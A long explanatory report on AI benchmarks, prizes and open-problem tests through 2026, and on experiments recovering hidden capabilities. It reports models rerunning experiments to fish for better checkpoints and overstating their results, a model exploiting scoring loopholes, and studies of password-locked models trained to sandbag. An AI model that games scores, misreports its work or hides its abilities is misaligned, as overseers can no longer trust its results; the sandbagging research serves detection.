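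The foundation then opened a second leaderboard that allowed internet access and set no limit on computing power, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Others soon built on Greenblatt's result. Jeremy Berman, who later led the new leaderboard, writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024) that after reading about that result he wondered whether existing models "might actually possess the necessary intelligence and understanding to solve ARC" if someone pushed them hard enough. According to ARC Prize, researchers at MIT and Cornell reached 47.5% on hidden puzzles with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each new puzzle's examples before it answers.

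### How contest limits kept the prize unclaimed

The 2024 contest ended in November with 1,430 teams and a winning score of 53.5%. Another team scored 55.5% but could not win because it would not publish its code. Six weeks later, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on a hidden set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The second score was above the 85% needed for the grand prize, but the prize stayed unclaimed because o3 was a private model running on far more hardware than the contest allowed.

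In 2025 the foundation moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that take people about five minutes each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. A team at the chipmaker NVIDIA had the best score, 24.03%, at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle. Second place scored 16.53%.

Companies with no such limits did better, though none reached 85% that year. ARC Prize (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro draft, check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, which is about 150 times what the contest winner spent. The contest score was a fair measure of what small open models could do cheaply in late 2025, but far too low an estimate of what AI could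 do.

Chollet and colleagues judged in January 2026 that engineering problems, more than missing science, kept accuracy below 85%. The contest results of December 4, 2026 support that judgment. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Chen's system ran offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The score matters more than the payment, because the foundation had promised that year's grand prize to the best team regardless of its score.

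It is harder to say whether 85% was already possible under contest conditions in November 2025. Open models improved during the following year, and many more people took part, with 8,466 teams across the foundation's two 2026 contests. Better open models cannot explain every gain, though. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, well above the 2025 winner's 24%, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. Someone with the right idea could probably have beaten the 2025 winner that year, but there is no similar evidence that anyone could have reached 85%.

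### ARC-AGI-3

On March 25, 2026, the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, has a few possible moves, and must discover the rules and the goal. The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 hidden. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them finished.

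Systems score higher for finishing levels in fewer moves. If a strong human player finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI system takes *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In the official tests, the foundation stopped a system after roughly five times the human number of moves, so any level it finished earned at least about 4%.

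At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The models finished almost no levels, so inefficient play alone could not explain their scores.

The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, also describes an experiment in which the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model search its history of moves by writing code. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without that harness.

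The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards general intelligence, because their benefits may not carry over to new games. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model performs unaided. But the 97.1% result does show a latent capability, because Opus 4.6 could already play that game well with the right harness on the day its official score was close to zero. Whether it could also play the other game well is still uncertain, because one harness failing is weak evidence that every harness would.

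Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% on hidden games. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside developers were reporting far higher scores on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Their harness scored about 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games in the official setup. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other harnesses at 99% to 100%, costing $400 to about $3,000.

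These scores are hard to interpret because anyone could study the public games in advance. Zeng and colleagues also ran a second model on any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the total.

### The dispute over settings

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official test had handicapped its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

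OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that record with OpenAI's 38.3%, but the record appears to be a score on hidden games, while OpenAI's is from public ones. The choice of games can make a large difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones.

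Chollet largely accepted the objection. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but said that general settings open to every customer were fair. He thought this could make companies' results less comparable, but found that acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. One uses a standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other uses a provider adapter, which relies on each company's own system for preserving reasoning and handling long records.

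The gap between the standard harness and the adapter was large for the next major model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 3, reports 62.7% on hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 rather than $26,000, because the model did not have to repeat its reasoning. Raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter, where medium effort already scored 98.4%.

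Faisal reports that by the December results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

Contest entrants again trailed the big companies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and nobody won it. The best entry, from the research company Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a perfect score, but it did not count because ARC Prize barred entrants from using commercial models during scoring and required them to publish their code. Two years earlier, o3 had also reached the target outside the contest, and that prize went unclaimed too.

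AI scores on these games were below 1% in April 2026, but within five months AI could play them. It is less clear how much of that ability existed at launch. Opus 4.6 could evidently play some of the games well with the right harness. The most direct check would be to test the March models on the hidden games with July's better harnesses, but nobody has published such a test.

### Olympiads and research mathematics

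In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets announced the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize. The firm reserved $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach, in an approved competition, the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. It also offered smaller prizes for progress. In 2024 a team called Numina solved 29 of 50 hidden problems, and in 2025 an NVIDIA team solved 34 of 50 harder ones.

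In July 2025, 20 months after the announcement, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both companies had worked on olympiad problems before the prize existed. They also kept these systems private, which made them ineligible for the $5 million, so the money was clearly not their main motive. NVIDIA's team, like the ARC contestants, had to use open models on limited hardware, and its score was a poor guide to what the leading companies could do.

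FrontierMath offered no prize. Its Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The model also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI system had solved.

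Most of the famous prizes took longer than those 14 months to win. The effort behind the rise is hard to measure because companies do not publish how much they spend on training models in mathematics. But they had good reasons to spend heavily, since mathematical answers are easy to check and high scores are good advertising.

### What caused the gains

Scores can rise because people work on a particular target, because models are improving at most things, or because test material has found its way into training. The first possibility is easiest to isolate when somebody tests the same model before and after changing the software around it:

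| Model | Test | Plain setup | Changed setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | under 10% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The model did not change, so a better model cannot explain these gains. Leaked training material is also unlikely to explain them, since the model had absorbed the same material in both runs. But people can overfit a harness too, by building in what they know about the tasks. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that replays human moves to score 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The GPT-6 Astra comparison is the most convincing of the five, because it used hidden games and because preserving a model's reasoning requires no knowledge of any game.

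The table probably overstates what a typical harness change achieves, because developers tend to publish the changes that worked. Tufa Labs won an interim prize in June with a small open model, and ARC Prize (2026) reported that hand-built tools had made the model worse. The team credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model images of the game.

When different models were tested with about the same plain harness, the best score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% by December. The foundation may have adjusted the harness along the way, but most of the rise must come from better models.

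It is much harder to tell whether those models improved in general or because their makers trained them for this test. A company can generate thousands of similar games and train on them without telling anyone. But the models were also getting better at tasks that had little to do with ARC. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*. General improvement therefore probably accounts for much of the rise. Results on an unannounced new kind of game would be better evidence.

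The effects of targeted effort and general progress are easier to separate in the early contests. Entrants beat Netflix's system in about a week, too short a time for general progress to matter, so targeted effort must have been enough. In chess, much of the thousandfold increase in speed came from improvements in computer chips that would have happened without any prize.

### Leaks and fresh tests

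There is direct evidence that ARC material has reached the models. ARC puzzles store colors as numbers, and the foundation's test prompt for ARC-AGI-2 did not mention ARC or which color each number stood for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still used ARC's color code in its reasoning, writing that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The foundation believes that models had become overfitted to both sets of puzzles, but it could not tell whether companies had done this on purpose or how much it had helped.

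A model can improve its score on the hidden puzzles without having seen them. A developer can have it invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process millions of times. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, few of them will still be new to the model. NVIDIA's winning entry in 2025 also openly used synthetic puzzles. This is a legitimate way to make AI solve ARC puzzles, but the resulting score is too high as a measure of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems.

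Fresh hidden tests are the usual safeguard. ARC Prize compares scores on public and hidden tasks over time, because a narrowing gap may mean that the hidden tasks are leaking. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set was harder to begin with. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize described the public games as materially easier in its launch paper but as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores are consistent with the public games being easier.

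A new version of a benchmark is also an imperfect test for overfitting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, models that had done well on the first version did very badly. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could greater difficulty, since people take about ten times as long to solve the new puzzles. A better test would use new puzzles that people find as hard as the old ones.

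FrontierMath allows a partial check on whether leaked answers raised a model's score. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. In January 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it couldn't. If leaked answers had driven the score, the model should have done better on the first group. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the result makes large-scale cheating unlikely for that model.

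Open problems are safer still, because nobody has an answer to leak. Neither the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the cycle double cover conjecture could have come from a leaked answer key. These results make it much more believable that the rise on Tier 4 was mostly real.

Leaks probably inflated the scores on the first two sets of ARC puzzles by an unknown amount. On ARC-AGI-3, the sudden jumps came mainly from changes to harnesses and settings, and the steadier rise came from better models. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models lack a capability, particularly in the first few months, when few people have tried different setups.

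These targets also provided a signal that an answer was right, which many unattempted milestones lack. Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI could reliably take over a task if the task provided such a signal and the model had enough background knowledge. Greenblatt's method depended on checking whether each candidate program reproduced the examples in an ARC task. A bank trying to build a telephone agent that callers do not find annoying has no such test to run thousands of times a day, so the speed of progress on ARC is a poor guide to how long the bank would need.

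## How AI systems do on tasks nobody had targeted

People worked for years on the ARC puzzles and the olympiad, which were public targets. An unattempted milestone has had no such attention. The closest comparison is a task that no AI company is known to have trained for and no contest has covered, because giving it to an existing model shows whether the model already had the ability.

It is hard to be sure that nobody targeted a task, because AI companies keep their training data secret. Testers therefore use questions with unpublished answers, problems that nobody has solved, or games that few people play. These precautions make memorized answers unlikely, but the model may still have trained on the same kind of task.

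### Unpublished physics calculations

The most striking success comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could find whose answers were easy to verify, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used unpublished results from their own notes. More often, they altered a calculation from a recent paper. One problem moved a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took an author of the original paper about a day and would have taken other experts several.

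The researchers gave 50 such problems to five agents, each a model in an ordinary commercial harness, with no hints. Each agent tried each problem once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem attempted. The one problem it missed, which no other agent solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, who then found subtle errors in their own solutions, the corrected solutions matched the model's answers.

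Faulty answer keys seem to be a wider problem in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts regrade leading benchmarks and found that some of the evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated the tests. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest models were more than 95% accurate on 75 problems in quantum field theory.

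So the ability to do this kind of calculation already existed, and a budget of about $3 with no special prompting was enough to reveal it. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. For an untried calculation of the same kind, a reasonable starting probability of success would be 0.9 or more with GPT-6 Astra, but only about 0.5 with the two open models.

That estimate applies to a narrow class that Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, which a physicist can solve by extending a known result with known techniques. Some contributors had also used AI tools while working out their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked. AI agents were already useful to physicists, but they had not made a notable breakthrough in the field on their own. Chandra and colleagues had the impression, which they could not quantify, that agents asked to suggest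 new problems dwell on uninteresting details. They also found agents poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first was too hard.

### The Erdős problems

Open problems in mathematics avoid the risk of leaked answers. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Some of those listed as open had been solved decades earlier in papers most mathematicians had forgotten. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten of them.

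AI systems also began to find new solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Those problems had stayed open mostly because they got little attention, and a specialist could probably have solved them too.

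Neglect does not explain every success. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, on which mathematicians had published many papers. Erdős had posed the question in 1946 and offered $500 for an answer. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom complained that the earlier, much easier solutions had led some people to assume wrongly that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and that nobody had tried to prove them.

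Announcements like these do not provide a success rate. As the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A community wiki had recorded about 60 cases of AI working on Erdős problems with little human help and no comparable earlier result, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), but it does not record everything that people tried. Four projects did fix their list of problems in advance:

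| Problems attempted | How the problems were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 700 conjectures on Bloom's site | Labeled open | 5 apparently new solutions, 8 found in old papers |
| 353 statements of Erdős problems | Already written in Lean, a proof-checking language | 9 resolved |
| 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* | Picked by Bloom as hard and interesting | 2 resolved at $300 each, 5 with more attempts |
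| 10 problems in the second round of First Proof | Already solved by mathematicians, but unpublished | 7 solved by at least one of four systems |

The projects used different AI systems, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the problem sets, but the difference between 7 in 10 and a few in 100 is still large enough to matter. First Proof's organizers knew that each problem had a short proof, while some of the open conjectures may be impossible to prove with present methods. Most problems on the two longest lists also stayed open, even though those lists included obscure ones. Some problems may have been easy targets because they had been neglected, but most neglected problems were still too hard for the systems used on them.

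Adamczewski and Bloom's test gives the best record of failures. Each of five models attempted all 68 conjectures once, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to write its proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. These brought the total resolved to five, for more than $220,000 of computing.

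Success rates varied greatly between conjectures. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, always for less than $300. It resolved a third conjecture in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. All 172 of its attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence about a problem of unknown difficulty, as in the earlier model with an unknown rate *r*. Even three failures in a row would happen about 30% of the time on a conjecture that Astra could resolve in one attempt out of three.

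The two problems that Astra always resolved also show how quickly an ability can appear. The other four models, including OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. At $300, these proofs were probably beyond the older models but easy for Astra.

The conjecture that Astra resolved six times concerned infinite networks of points and lines that are almost two-colorable, meaning two colors are nearly enough to color the points so that connected points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of these networks would need infinitely many colors, and mathematicians who agreed would have looked for an example. Astra proved that there is none, because three colors are enough if the network is close enough to two-colorable. The argument is elementary, and one of Astra's attempts produced it for $47.

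Requiring a Lean proof makes the results understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. But the conjectures differ from most neglected problems, because Bloom chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

### What scores on other tasks predict

When nobody has tested a task, a model's results on everything else are the obvious substitute. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number for each model, called a general factor, can summarize much of the pattern. In a common version of this idea, a model's expected score on a task is

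1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's general ability, *D* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Other benchmarks provide a good estimate of *C*. They do not provide *D*, and for an unattempted milestone *D* is what we want to know. A general factor is therefore better at predicting which model will do best on a new task than at predicting whether any model can do it.

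An overall capability score is imperfect even for ranking models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra, 167 to 164.

An index built from benchmarks also mostly covers tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI instead gave models work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models earned 65% of the available credit on average. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the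 standard for an employee.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured how widely task difficulty varies between fields. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Other fields showed similar exponential growth from very different starting points. In an early version of the comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter than in most other fields. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

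A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, or about two years of progress if each doubling takes four months and about four years if each takes seven. A model that looks strong in other fields may fail completely at an untested task in a lagging field, and a model released a few years later may do the task without anyone having worked on it. But METR could compare only fields with scored tasks and known human completion times, so the comparison may leave out the fields that lag most.

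### Judging research

AI has done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

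Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks, so the general factor seems to be of little use for predicting performance on this task.

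The models may not be quite this bad. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the setup gave judges too few resources to form a considered opinion. And since the answer key consists of researchers' preferences, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

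Other tests have had similar results. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models judged 327 research proposals that experts had also assessed, and approved about 65% of those the experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt cut this to 15%. But the macro F1 score, an overall measure of accuracy, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, probably because the harsher prompt also made the models reject many sound proposals. The prompt changed how strict the models were much more than how well they could tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

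*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the scientific literature as of 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. This weakens the objection that the comparison measures only conformity and that the unusual proposals might be overlooked opportunities.

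METR added open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

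### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that directly tested whether AI models could invent a new method. A recent paper had introduced a way of training a language model on its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had finished training before the paper appeared, so they could not have seen it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours on graphics processors and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

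Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch accounted for this and excluded disallowed improvements. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better number, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Both write-ups overstated how good and original the results were.

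The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably trained on the paper, and Astra searched Epoch's starting code for the method's name. The task was therefore no longer a useful test of how they do on untargeted problems. They still did not match the paper's results, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar split between engineering and ideas in two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

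### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Many of these results fit a pattern in which AI tends to do well on an untargeted task if a computer can check the answer, and poorly if success is a matter of judgment. Part of the reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a reliable way to recognize success. Newsroom America's account, which draws on MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Skills that a model learns this way can carry over to a new calculation or proof.

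Checking also helps while a model is working. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model could write part of a proof, see whether Lean accepted it, and try again for many hours. A model has no similar way to find out that it has picked the wrong research proposal.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Computers can't reliably check whether a proposal reads well, yet the AI proposals in *IdeaTaste* came closest to the human papers in presentation. Models are trained on a great deal of good writing, and imitating it may be enough to present a proposal well. So an open-ended task can still be within reach if there are plenty of good examples to learn from.

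Epoch's experiment on training methods is an exception of the opposite kind, because the models could measure their results and still failed. One difference is that testing each idea required a training run, so even 3,000 hours allowed far fewer trials than a proof checker does. Models have done better where a run is short. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes the task of training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, which people had worked on only moderately. Fable 5 beat the record, though it also exploited loopholes in the scoring.

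Easy checking may still help AI systems more with refining known ideas than with finding new ones. The company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every winning technique resembled something already in the literature. The same might be true of many mathematical proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famous open problem.

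### Unfamiliar games

Games are a good test of the pattern because they have scores and developers are unlikely to have trained models much on obscure ones. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) used Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness adventure card game. Models received the rulebook and a list of the cards, played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so models could experiment in the earlier ones without lowering their scores.

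GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly improved at the card game. They probably did better on their first try than many beginners would, but they stayed far below an experienced player, who completed 20 of 21 objectives. The models lost 2.1 cards per round to the game's hazards, compared with 0.6 for the experienced player and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

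A clear score was therefore not enough. A model can't try a move and undo it, as it can with a line of a proof, and one playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The model also has to work out which of many decisions caused a bad result. A strategy guide raised the models' scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, and Epoch later found a larger effect with a more detailed guide. Part of the problem was therefore finding good strategies. Giving the models more computing tools made no significant difference in a few informal trials. Epoch thinks focused training could help and that companies probably haven't prioritized it. These models predate the ones that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games in the autumn of 2026, so newer models may learn faster from practice.

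A programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI system that can beat Gambonanza, a video game based loosely on chess. The system may use only the pixels on the screen and the mouse. Its builders can write any program in advance as long as it contains no logic specific to the game, and the system must play without human help. vjeux chose a game with no time limit and an obvious measure of progress, and beat it in about two hours of casual play.

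The offer has no expiry date, and no winner was publicly known as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the task is hard, because nobody has published a count of serious attempts and the reward is small. If an entry takes a week of an engineer's time, worth perhaps $3,000, even someone certain that AI can do the task would need a better than 30% chance of winning the prize to come out ahead. Success on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also come without instructions, suggests that a current model could probably work out the rules and a strategy. Reading a commercial game's screen and clicking in the right places may be harder, since computer use lagged far behind in METR's comparison.

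vjeux reserved the right to switch to a similar game if Gambonanza's rules and strategies enter the models' training data. But AI companies do not publish that data, so it would be hard to know when to switch.

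## Experiments on how much ability better elicitation uncovers

GPT-5.5 hardly improved at a card game with practice, but we can't tell how well it might have played with better elicitation, because the upper limit of a model's ability is unknown. Researchers can get around this by training a model to hide a skill they know it has. They then try to recover the skill without using what they know about how it was hidden, and compare the result with the model's known limit. These experiments are also relevant to the concern that a model might deliberately underperform on a test.

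### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, they imitated a much weaker model. The hidden skills were writing programs, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining mistakes in code. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

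The main way to recover a skill was fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a complete program.

Training the model on examples from one area of mathematics also restored its hidden ability in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. Results on the exam questions varied more by subject.

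Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the answers came from Llama 7B, an older model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own full ability, however many examples it was trained on. This is a problem for unattempted milestones that no person or model can yet demonstrate, because nobody can supply good examples.

If testers can at least recognize a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. It recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. Pythia-1B rarely solved a problem, so training had few successes to reinforce. When a locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

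### Later tests of the same methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden skills. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked for code generation. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, failed, and Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning.

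Le and colleagues then tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning again recovered the hidden skill at multiple-choice questions. So did a new version of steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. The earlier failure of steering was therefore specific to the version used, and this working version appeared about a year and a half later.

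Fine-tuning can fail too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on versions of the open model Mistral. Some were password-locked, and others had also undergone circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it would otherwise use the skill. The accuracy of one Mistral model, in percent, was:

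| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 58.4 |

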